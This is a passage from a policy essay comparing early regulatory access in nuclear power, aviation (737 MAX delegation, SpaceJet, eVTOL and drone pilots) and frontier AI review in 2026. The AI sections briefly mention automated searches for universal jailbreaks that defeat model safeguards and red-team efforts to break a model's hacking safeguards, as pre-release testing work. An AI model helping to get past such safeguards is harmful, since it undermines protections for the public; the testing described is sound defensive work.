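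The FAA accepted the argument. The House committee reported that some experts believe the modern display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes, but nobody can know whether it would have saved either aircraft.

The most important change was in the software. The new engines were larger and sat further forward and higher on the wings, which in some conditions made the nose tend to rise. If the nose rises too far, the aircraft can stall, meaning its wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. Boeing hadn't told airline pilots about MCAS before the Lion Air flight in October 2018, when the software pushed the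 nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it.

### What the FAA did not learn

Boeing's unit did most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The delegation scheme was supposed to leave well-understood and low-risk items to companies so that FAA engineers could focus on new or safety-critical ones. This works only if the FAA knows which items are new or critical. Boeing had not classed MCAS as safety-critical; doing so would have brought closer scrutiny.

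In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. In 2013 Boeing wanted to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function because it feared higher costs and more certification work and pilot training, and an employee representing the FAA agreed.

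Three years later, a representative asked colleagues whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. Both problems occurred in each crash. Boeing never properly dealt with the questions, and the representative didn't take them to the FAA. Another representative knew in 2017 and 2018 that Boeing was delivering jets with a faulty alert, which should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed but didn't work on most of the fleet.

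The committee noted that some of this silence broke no rule. Boeing had no duty to hand over the simulator result, for example. The representatives were also in a difficult position, because telling the FAA about a problem could delay their employer's most important product. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

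### What the inquiries concluded

In their report on the House investigation, the committee's Democratic staff attributed the FAA's failure to regulatory capture. The report's language is harsh, but other inquiries supported much of its substance. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

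The DOT Office of Inspector General, the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, was more restrained, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the MAX. But it also found that FAA officials had significantly misunderstood the MCAS software, and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash, and that Boeing's certification unit was not independent enough. An international panel of regulators similarly found that officials had followed the changed-product rule, which worked well for checking one change at a time but didn't require them to examine how multiple changes would interact.

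These findings are more alarming than rule-breaking, because following the rules more strictly would not have been enough. They also make it harder to say how far the industry had captured the FAA. The best evidence for capture comes from two cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, one about rudder cables on the MAX and one about lightning protection on the 787. Neither issue caused the crashes. The evidence on MCAS suggests a more ordinary problem, in which officials relied on Boeing to tell them what was important.

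The FAA has delegated work for more than fifty years, and American air travel became much safer over that time, so the case doesn't show that delegation is always unsafe. Other countries' regulators also delegate, and a company's engineers often know its aircraft best. Direct government inspection doesn't guarantee quality either. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the inspector general's office found that the FAA's own processes for checking Boeing's factories were ineffective.

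Boeing kept its delegated authority throughout. In 2015, before the MAX was certified, the company paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, some of which concerned employees who were supposed to represent the FAA but had argued for Boeing instead. It risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits over roughly the period of the violations exceeded $80 billion. The FAA took back one task in 2019, the final approval of individual MAX jets before delivery, and returned part of it in September 2025. The FAA's *AC ODA Policy External FAQs* (2026), a guide to delegation for pilot testing, calls the authority "a privilege, not a right". But an FAA office of 47 people could hardly have taken over the work of 1,500, so a threat to withdraw all of Boeing's authority was never very credible.

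Some reforms are unfinished. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and the October 2025 order gives the FAA a clearer process for dealing with companies that interfere with their units. The inspector general's office advised the FAA to update the changed-product rule, but that recommendation was still open in mid-2026. In the FAA's scorecards for 2024, companies with delegated authority had more cases of significant non-compliance and lower performance scores, though a new rating scale may explain part of the drop.

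The regulator's trust didn't protect Boeing commercially, either. By January 2020 the company put the cost of the crashes at almost $19 billion, more than twice what it had saved by not designing a new aircraft, judging by Aboulafia's figures.

### A newcomer: Mitsubishi's SpaceJet

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries launched a regional jet, later renamed the SpaceJet, in 2008 and promised the first delivery for 2013. The company had built parts for Boeing for decades, including the wings of the 787, and had the support of the Japanese government. But no Japanese company had taken a passenger airliner through certification since the 1960s, and Japan's regulator had almost as little recent experience.

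Mitsubishi postponed the first delivery six times. The clearest certification failure emerged in January 2017, more than a year after the first flight, when Mitsubishi announced that it had to move electronic equipment and reroute wiring to meet safety requirements. This delayed the project by two more years. An experienced maker would probably have separated the critical systems from the start, so that one leak or explosion could not disable them all.

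Mitsubishi responded by hiring foreign engineers who had certified aircraft before. In 2018 the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier sued, alleging that some of its former employees had taken confidential certification documents to Mitsubishi. Whether or not the claim had merit, the lawsuit suggests that some valuable knowledge about certification isn't in the published rules.

When Mitsubishi cancelled the SpaceJet programme in February 2023, it admitted that it had not understood at first how complex type certification was. It also said that the jet still needed a great deal of money, that some of its technology was no longer new, and that its main market was doubtful. Contracts between American airlines and their pilots limit the size and weight of the jets that regional partners may fly, and the first SpaceJet was too heavy for the usual limit. Mitsubishi had expected the pilots' unions to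 relax the limit, but they didn't. The company froze most of the work in 2020, after the pandemic cut airlines' schedules.

The two years lost in 2017 account for about a quarter of the eight-year delay. Certification problems contributed to some of the other delays, but so did a change in the wing material and late work by suppliers. A lack of know-how was therefore a major cause of the failure, but not sufficient by itself. If Mitsubishi had known the rules perfectly, it might have delivered the jet before the pandemic, but the jet would still have been too heavy for many American regional airlines.

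Bombardier's history supports this reading, because it shows that an experienced firm with a good, certified aircraft can still run out of money before it sells enough of them. Bombardier had certified many aircraft before its C Series airliner won approval in 2015. But the programme was late and far over budget, and in 2018 Bombardier gave Airbus a majority stake in it for no cash.

The SpaceJet isn't direct evidence against the FAA's delegation scheme. Mitsubishi applied first to the Japanese regulator, and American approval would have followed from Japanese approval. The company had trouble meeting the requirements themselves, and they would have been no easier to meet if the FAA had delegated to fewer companies or to none.

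### Flying air taxis before certification

In 2025 the American government also began to offer a privilege to newcomers. Several companies are developing eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, to serve as air taxis and carry cargo. An executive order in June created a pilot programme that lets selected projects operate these aircraft before the FAA has fully certified them. Like the reactor pilot of the same year, the programme lets companies gain experience while the usual approval is pending.

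Only state, local, tribal or territorial governments could apply, and each needed at least one private partner based in the United States, according to AASHTO Journal's *FAA Launches Advanced Air Mobility Pilot Project*. The application portal opened on September 12, 2025. Officials judged proposals partly on how much they would help fit the new aircraft into ordinary air traffic and demonstrate new kinds of service, according to the AAAE's *Regulatory Alert* (2026).

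On March 9, 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced eight winning eVTOL pilot projects in *The Future of Aviation Is Here* (2026). They were chosen from more than 30 proposals and cover 26 states, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOT and FAA Announce eIPP Participants* (2026). *DOT and FAA Pick Eight eVTOL Pilot Projects Across 26 States*, from the news aggregator Particle News, lists the project leaders as the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, six states and the city of Albuquerque. The planned services include city air taxis, medical transport and flights to offshore energy sites.

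DroneXL (2026) named seven aircraft companies among the participants: Archer, Joby, BETA Technologies, Wisk, Electra, Elroy Air and Reliable Robotics. Most are young firms that have never sold an airliner, so the programme doesn't only reward established manufacturers, though Boeing owns Wisk and Toyota is a major investor in Joby. BETA is in seven of the eight projects, more than any other manufacturer, according to *BETA x eVTOL Integration Pilot Program*, by BETA Technologies. Governments chose their partners before federal officials chose the projects, so a company that could negotiate with many states at once had more chances to win. That favours firms with money and staff, even if the officials were impartial.

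The programme gives manufacturers a substantial privilege. EVXL's *DOT & FAA Select 8 eVTOL Projects Across 26 States* (2026) reported that the aircraft would use busy airports with active air traffic control, and that some flights would carry paying customers. A manufacturer outside the programme would normally have to finish certification before it could sell tickets.

The programme does not replace type certification, however. Particle News reported that the FAA said it was no shortcut to the market and that an aircraft must already be in the formal certification process to take part. This is a reasonable precaution when passengers may be on board, but it also means that a start-up with only a design could not compete for a place.

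Morgan Lewis expected the projects to be operating by June 2026. On July 14 the FAA (2026) announced that BETA and United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had worked with Pennsylvania's transport department to test flying medical organs from Virginia to Maryland. The FAA called this a major milestone, but a test flight is far from a regular service, and it is little evidence of whether the programme has given BETA a lead over its competitors.

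*The eIPP*, from the FAA, states that the agency will work with partners on initial operations tailored to their aircraft and location. The companies will therefore spend months with FAA staff, learning how officials think about noise, charging, weather and traffic. Their data will also inform the rules that later operators must follow.

If participants get their type certificates before other air-taxi makers, that alone won't prove the pilot helped them, since the states had good reason to pick companies already close to certification. A fairer comparison would take two companies at the same stage in March 2026, one inside the programme and one outside, and measure how long each took from then to get certified.

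### What experience adds to size and money

The changed-product rule is probably the largest regulatory advantage established aircraft makers have, but it has little to do with early access. Competitors could have read everything Boeing knew about the rule. The benefit goes to whoever owns an approved aircraft, and a newcomer receives it as soon as the FAA certifies its first one. Publishing drafts earlier or opening meetings to everyone would not change this. Only narrowing the rule's exceptions would, and that would also make useful improvements to old aircraft more expensive.

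Delegated certification is closer to the privileges in dispute over AI, because it depends on a company's history with the regulator. Scale also matters a great deal, since a manufacturer with 200 engineers could not staff a unit like Boeing's even if the FAA offered it one. It is unknown how much time delegation saves. The FAA could show this by publishing how many weeks comparable findings take with and without it. If the gap is large, hiring more FAA engineers would help companies outside the scheme without reducing safety.

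Mitsubishi's biggest disadvantage was not knowing what regulators would accept in practice. Some of this knowledge can't be shared because it comes from years of making mistakes. Some is recorded in the papers in which the FAA and an applicant settle difficult points, but these usually stay private because they describe the company's design. The FAA could publish the general lessons without the designs. The FDA did something similar for drug-coated stents, and its guidance shortened the wait for later makers.

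Early permission can also give companies experience that helps them qualify for delegation. Eligibility requires experience with FAA procedures, which the companies in the air-taxi pilot are now gaining while their competitors wait. The FAA may give this experience little weight, because flying organs between states is different from finding that a wing complies with the rules. But if it does count, the companies chosen in March 2026 will be able to apply sooner for the right to certify their own aircraft.

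## Whether firms with early access shape the rules

The FAA will draw on the air-taxi pilot program when it writes later rules, so the companies chosen to fly early may also gain a say in those rules. A company can shape a rule in three ways. It can supply the facts officials base the rule on, such as flight records that nobody else has. Officials can treat its design as the normal one and write the rule around it, whether or not the company asked them to. Or the company can bargain over the text, for instance by asking for a shorter deadline or an exemption. Bargaining depends most on early access, because a company needs to see a clause before it can object to it.

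### How to tell influence from good advice

A rule may suit an industry even though the industry did nothing to obtain it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that few studies of regulatory capture have shown more than a match between a rule and an industry's interests. Officials may have represented a legitimate interest, or the company and the public may have wanted the same thing. Engstrom (2013) adds that to claim capture, one must compare the actual policy with the one that would have served the public, which people define differently.

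One way around this is to use the law to define the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposed comparing a regulator's policy with the intent of the statutes Congress has passed. This works fairly well for nuclear power and aviation, but it helps little with the American AI review, which rests on an executive order rather than a statute.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition by Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School under which the industry itself must also have intended to shift regulation away from the public interest and acted to do so. Even then, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, there is no accepted standard for how much bias counts as capture, and people often infer capture after a disaster simply because regulation failed to prevent it.

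A developer might tell officials that two weeks are enough to review a model. If testers' logs show that they usually finish in ten days, the advice is good, even though it also suits the developer. If the logs show that they usually need five weeks and officials choose two anyway, the decision has probably helped the developer and harmed the public. The best evidence of the developer's influence would be drafts of the rule from before and after it commented, along with the officials' reasons for each change. It would also help to know whether people with nothing to gain gave the same advice.

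### How light water became the standard

American power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the core and slow neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used their success to illustrate technological lock-in. If a technology improves as people build and use more of it, an early lead can decide the market, even if a rival would have been better in the long run. Cowan attributed light water's lead largely to the US Navy's early adoption and heavy development of it for submarines.

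In an invented example, the first light-water plant costs $100 million, the first gas-cooled plant costs $90 million, and the cost of each type falls by 10% whenever the number built doubles. The eighth light-water plant then costs about $73 million. A power company will now choose light water over a first gas-cooled plant at $90 million, although the eighth gas-cooled plant would have cost only about $66 million.

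The claim that light water was inferior is open to dispute. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* makes the weaker claim that light water was "not an obvious choice" over gas-cooled or heavy-water designs, and that gas-cooled reactors had at first seemed likely to dominate. The lock-in argument holds even if light water was not inferior, because it requires only an early lead.

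Cowan's theory concerns the market, but American safety rules developed in a similar way. In November 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, issued draft design criteria. The AEC staff paper *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967) explains that these were mostly principles the staff had already used to judge applications. The criteria therefore reflected "the predominating experience with water reactors", although the staff thought they would generally suit other types too.

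Twenty-two people and organisations commented. They included Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox, which made water reactors, as well as General Atomic and Atomics International, which were developing other kinds. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, sent in a complete rewrite. General Electric, one of the two leading reactor makers, is not on the list of commenters. It may have commented through the Forum, but it also had less need to comment because the staff's past reviews already included its reactors.

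The 1967 proposal had offered guidance for every type of reactor. The final version, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants "similar in design and location" to those that already had construction permits, and offered only guidance for the rest. The developer of a water-cooled reactor therefore had a list to work through, while the developer of a sodium-cooled reactor also had to work out which items applied.

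The criteria on emergency cooling, for instance, assume that the largest coolant pipe might break. In a water reactor the coolant is under high pressure, so much of it would flash into steam. A reactor cooled by molten salt can run at close to atmospheric pressure, so its developer would have to explain why a different accident matters more. The wording about plants "similar in design and location" was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces them.

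This is probably not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the staff seem to have written what they knew into the rules without anyone pushing them. The rules still favoured the makers of water reactors for half a century.

### How Part 53 departs from it

New licensing rules, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. The NRC (2026) described its older rules as "built around light-water reactor technology" and said that developers using Part 53 would no longer need exemptions from requirements meant for water reactors. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the new rules leave out the general design criteria. Each applicant must instead work out what could go wrong with its design and show that the plant meets broad safety limits. One limit, which molten-salt and water-cooled plants can meet in different ways, caps the radiation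 dose at the edge of the site during the first hours of an accident that the plant must be able to withstand.

Part 53 is optional, and makers of conventional reactors may use it too. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) notes that its flexibility comes with higher expectations for an applicant's risk calculations, so a start-up may avoid the cost of seeking exemptions but have to pay for risk analysts instead.

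The NRC wrote the rule largely in public. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) reports nearly six years of work and dozens of public meetings. In its published replies, the NRC (2026) lists 152 submissions containing 915 comments. Participation was narrower than those totals suggest, because one small company, Hybrid Power Technologies, sent at least 32 submissions and one person with no stated affiliation sent at least 27, together almost two-fifths of all submissions.

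Their repeated comments had little effect. Hybrid Power Technologies argued that the NRC had no legal basis for using its guidance documents to approve industry standards. The individual wanted a small panel of experts to handle each new type of reactor until it had run for five to seven years. The NRC rejected both and explained why. It also turned down several commenters who said the rule was still not flexible enough, though it loosened some specific requirements, including those on risk assessment.

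Industry had more influence through the method behind the rule. Morgan Lewis writes that an approach called the Licensing Modernization Project "lies at the heart of Part 53". The approach comes from a document by the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association descended from the Atomic Industrial Forum, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020. So industry shaped the rule even though the process was open. But any developer could read, use or criticize the document, and the companies that benefit most are those with unusual reactors, which the old rules had served badly.

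Even with a public record, readers can mistake why a rule changed. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a radiation-protection requirement that the NRC left out of its final rule. Commenters had raised the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and the NRC replied that its general radiation rules were sufficient. But in May 2025, between the proposal and the final rule, President Trump had ordered the NRC to reconsider that principle. A rule change may match an earlier comment because both followed the same political shift.

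### Who supplied the facts about drones

In October 2017 Trump ordered a pilot programme for drones that worked much like the later one for air taxis. State, local and tribal governments applied together with companies, and in May 2018 officials chose ten of 149 proposals. The winners' partners included FedEx and Wing, a sister company of Google. Amazon and DJI, the world's largest drone maker, were not selected. In his memorandum, Trump said the results should inform later rules.

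At the time, operators had to keep a drone in sight unless the FAA gave them a waiver, which made regular deliveries almost impossible. The pilot program let companies work with FAA staff on longer flights and collect records that few competitors had. Wing received the first air-carrier certificate for a drone company in April 2019, and UPS received one that October after carrying medical samples at a hospital in North Carolina.

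Such records are valuable to a regulator but can be narrow. Suppose a company reports two near misses in 100,000 deliveries. If the flights all took place over one quiet suburb, that rate is weak evidence of the risk near a busy heliport or from another company's heavier drone. A rule based on that rate would fit the first company's aircraft best, even if the figures were accurate.

In June 2021 the FAA asked a committee of nearly 90 organisations to recommend rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. An Amazon manager co-chaired the committee, so the company had a role in the rulemaking despite missing out on the pilot. The committee reported in March 2022, and the FAA proposed the new rules, known as Part 108, in August 2025.

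Two parts of the proposal closely follow the committee's advice. Manufacturers could declare that their drones meet industry standards, without going through ordinary type certification. And at low altitude, drones would generally have priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Pilots' groups on the committee, including the Air Line Pilots Association, had objected to giving drones this priority. Flight data can be used to measure how reliably drones detect other aircraft, but not to decide whether a drone company or the owner of an old crop-duster should have to buy the equipment. On that question, the companies were bargaining over the text. The FAA published the objections along with the committee's report, so outsiders can see which side the agency took.

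### Two aviation laws

Congress changed the rules on delegated certification twice in just over two years. The FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018 made full delegation the default. The agency had to delegate every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual, and it could limit a function only if a later inspection or investigation showed that safety and the public interest required it. The New York Times reported a year later that Boeing had lobbied for the change. Boeing had a reasonable argument, since FAA engineers were scarce and spent time on routine items, but it also stood to gain more from delegation than almost any other company.

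The first crash of a 737 MAX came three weeks after the law passed. The law can't have contributed, because the FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, but the crashes ended political support for delegating more. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 required the FAA to approve each new member of a company's certification unit individually. It also barred the agency from delegating findings on certain critical features until FAA staff had checked the company's assumptions about how pilots would react.

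The 2020 law set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had avoided this requirement on earlier versions of the MAX, but two more versions were still awaiting approval when the deadline came. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if every version had the same cockpit. Families of the crash victims objected. In December 2022 Congress exempted both versions but required Boeing to add other safety features across the MAX fleet.

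Boeing's argument about cockpits may well be right, because pilots who switch between versions can confuse two sets of warnings. Officials could test it in a simulator with pilots who don't work for Boeing. The company also had a large financial reason to make the argument, and its own slow progress had created the deadline problem.

### How AI companies reach policymakers

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the main interview study of industry influence on American AI policy, but it predates the 2026 framework. It draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European experts. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose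 models. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten named influence through academia, such as by funding university laboratories, and nine named information management, in which companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones. Seven mentioned officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives, and seven mentioned the media.

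A policy executive at a European think tank said the stage before anyone has drafted a proposal may be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like. If that is right, companies that talk to officials early have an advantage that a later comment period can't fully remove. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where officials lack the data to answer them.

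Most interviewees nevertheless did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost a billion dollars. Critics of early access in 2026 have mostly complained about rules that shut out competitors.

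The counts measure how many people thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any rule. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a table probably prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has happened. Their study is more useful for deciding which channels to investigate than for judging what companies have achieved through them.

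### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

The negotiations over Executive Order 14409 fit the interviewees' fear of weak rules. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the order with the draft Trump was due to sign on May 21. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners. Some in industry pushed for 14 days, and the signed order gives 30. Trump reportedly rejected the draft hours before the ceremony, after David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, raised concerns.

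If the 90-day and 14-day proposals were both serious, industry won 60 of the 76 days in dispute, or 79%. But 14 days may have been an opening bid. BGR describes the draft's 90-day review as voluntary, while The Next Web had reported that it would be mandatory. If it was mandatory, industry won much more than a 60-day reduction.

The White House never released the draft, so only people who had seen it or heard about it could ask for 14 days. This is the clearest case in American AI policy of private information giving companies a chance to change a rule. The companies may not have caused the change, because Trump was himself worried that the draft would weaken the American lead over China. It is also unclear whether 30 days is the wrong number. CAISI has done enough evaluations to know roughly how long they take. If it published a typical duration, outsiders could judge whether the shorter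 period leaves enough time.

### Standards that the companies write themselves

On September 29, six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing".

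The text leaves the companies to set the standards, and they agreed to meet regularly to do so. CNA (2026) reported that the deadlines came only when the companies met officials on December 3. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum internal standards, so an auditor may start work before there is a settled standard to audit against.

These companies are writing the first draft of the rules themselves, so they don't need to see an official one early. The accord says that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study described how this could help a large company, which can meet a law based on its existing practice at little extra cost while its competitors have to catch up. Suppose the six agree that every new model needs 500 hours of outside testing because they already do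 roughly that much. If Congress later copied the number, a small laboratory would have to pay for 500 hours even if its model needed only 100.

So far it is only a possibility that firms with early access will shape the rules, and some of the influence has gone from lawmakers to firms. Several states had already required transparency plans or incident reports from developers, and Illinois had required safety audits. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the same principles. The companies may have promised in September what they expected legislators to demand anyway. Antitrust law also limits their ability to set common standards, because competitors who meet to do so risk being sued, as several of them already have been.

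Other groups have a formal chance to be heard. On October 4 Trump announced a task force that is to consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Its report is due 120 days later, around February 1, about a day after the companies' own standards should be in place.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union gave model providers a formal role in writing the details of its rules. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Under the act, the EU's AI Office may invite all such providers to help write the code, while civil society groups, academics and others may support the process. The office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Providers also had separate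 workshops with the experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this gave providers privileged access.

The experts published three drafts before the final code of July 2025. In the third, they moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess to a list of risks they should consider. Providers had pushed for a narrower list, but some researchers also wanted the safety chapter to concentrate on the most extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so the change alone doesn't show which group persuaded the experts.

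The final code still went further than some providers wanted. It calls for independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with exceptions. Meta refused to sign, saying it went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most other large providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed all of it. Small developers who were never in a workshop could read each draft the day it appeared, which their American counterparts could not do with the August framework.

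### Rules that companies opposed and got anyway

Drone companies lost one of their most important arguments with the FAA despite exceptional access. In May 2020 the agency chose eight companies, including Wing, Amazon and Intel, to help it develop technical requirements for a system in which drones would report their identity and position over the internet. In its final rule, announced that December, the FAA dropped the internet requirement and told operators to use radio broadcasts instead. Wing objected publicly that people on the ground could use the broadcasts to track deliveries and learn about its customers. The FAA had received more than 50,000 comments on its proposal, many from hobbyists who disliked the cost of an internet connection or flew where there was no signal.

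AI companies didn't get everything they wanted from the June order either. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter review only "a minor win for the tech industry". The government still decides which models the scheme covers and has a say in which partners get them early, and companies had complained about much of what stayed in the text. Cooksey said the signed order was otherwise substantially the same as the earlier drafts. BGR is a lobbying firm, so it has some interest in presenting the dispute as unfinished, but its comparison of the two texts found only one other notable difference, a larger formal role for the Commerce Secretary.

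Nobody outside the talks can make the same comparison for the August framework. According to Axios, companies sent the administration their proposed changes to a draft. Comparing those proposals with the July 31 version would show which ones officials accepted and which they refused. Any written replies from officials might also give their reasons.

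## Whether frontier AI developers gain the same advantage

A developer that got every change it wanted in the August framework would still gain little unless those changes helped it sell more, spend less or launch sooner. Early contact with a regulator can help reactor and aircraft makers do these things, but their products last for decades and need approval before they go on sale. AI developers replace their models every few months, and no law requires them to get approval before releasing a new one.

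### Reactors, airliners and AI models

Companies at the August 4 briefing heard the framework's terms that day. Outsiders were still waiting 87 days later, on October 30, when the government refused to release the text. The leading developers' head start was probably longer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, the company had by then spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the June order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials also briefed Google and OpenAI in the spring. Counting from late April, the developers' head start was about six months by the end of October. By comparison, the industrial teams that read secret reactor files in the 1950s had about four years before other companies could apply for a permit.

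Reviewers' fees are a small part of the cost of a new reactor, about 6% of NuScale's reported spending on a generous estimate. The share is probably even smaller for AI. No reports on the framework mention a fee, so a developer mainly pays for its own preparation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. At an assumed $2 an hour, this would cost about $1.4 million, or 0.14% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The figure leaves out staff and outside testers, but OpenAI would presumably have done much of this work without any government review. The expense would be a greater burden for a small company than for OpenAI, but it would still be small compared with the cost of training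 a model strong enough to need a review.

A company needs a licence to sell electricity from a reactor and a type certificate to sell an airliner, but it may release an AI model without showing it to any official. The government can still restrict a model in other ways, as it showed in June.

Customers' alternatives also differ between industries. An airline that dislikes Boeing's terms can buy from Airbus, but regulators must approve Airbus's aircraft too. A power company can build a gas plant or a wind farm instead of a reactor. An AI customer can often download an open-weight model, and the framework reportedly doesn't cover such models.

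| | Reactors | Airliners | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the head start | About four years for the 1950s teams | Decades for the owner of an old certificate | Three to six months by the end of October 2026 |
| Cost of review against cost of development | About 6% for NuScale, on a rough estimate | Unknown | Probably under 1%, not counting delay |
| Legal approval before sale | Required | Required | Not required, but officials can restrict a model in other ways |
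| Time until the next product | Decades | Decades | About two months |
| Substitutes outside the approval system | Other sources of electricity | Almost none | Open-weight models, including Chinese ones |

The head start for airliners is the weakest parallel with AI, because it comes from owning an approved aircraft.

### What 30 days is worth

A 30-day review hurts a developer more when its next model arrives sooner. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, 69 days later. If a full review had delayed GPT-5.6 but not its successor, GPT-5.6 would have been OpenAI's newest model for 39 days instead of 69, or 43% less time. By comparison, 30 days is about 0.2% of a reactor's 40-year licence.

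The result depends on which releases are compared. DrMBL's *GPT-5.6 Release Preview* dates GPT-5.1 to November 12, 2025, and GPT-5.2 to December 11, 29 days later. A full 30-day review would have taken up that whole gap. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released six new versions in 295 days, an average of one every 49 days, so a 30-day review would take up 61% of the average gap. Some of those versions were small improvements, so the 69-day gap is probably a fairer guide to a major release.

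Even 43% may be too high. A developer can run the government's review alongside its own final tests, so the review might add only a few days. And if reviews delay every model by 30 days, each one remains the leading model for as long as before, and the developer loses only one month in total. But the public could also wait longer than 30 days, because the review comes before the release to trusted partners. With the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its planned general release, the delay would be 43 days, or 62% of the 69-day gap.

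The review delays only the developers that take part. A competitor with an equally strong model could skip it and lead the market for a month, unless customers insisted on a reviewed model. In nuclear power, no competitor can skip the review, because everyone needs the licence.

The value of the information privilege is harder to estimate. By October 30 it had lasted longer than the gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so a developer that knew the terms had time to plan a launch around them. Still, the leading developers may have little use for the exact threshold. In June OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that series, stayed below the "Critical" level for hacking on its own risk scale. GPT-6.2, released in November, reached that level, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If the government's threshold is anywhere near the abilities that worried officials in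 June, every new flagship will be well past it. The exact threshold matters most to developers whose models are close to it. Those are probably the ones trying to catch up, and there is little sign that officials briefed many of them.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. The government had already worked with Anthropic to test Fable's safeguards. In the weeks before the launch, officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

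On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls in this way.

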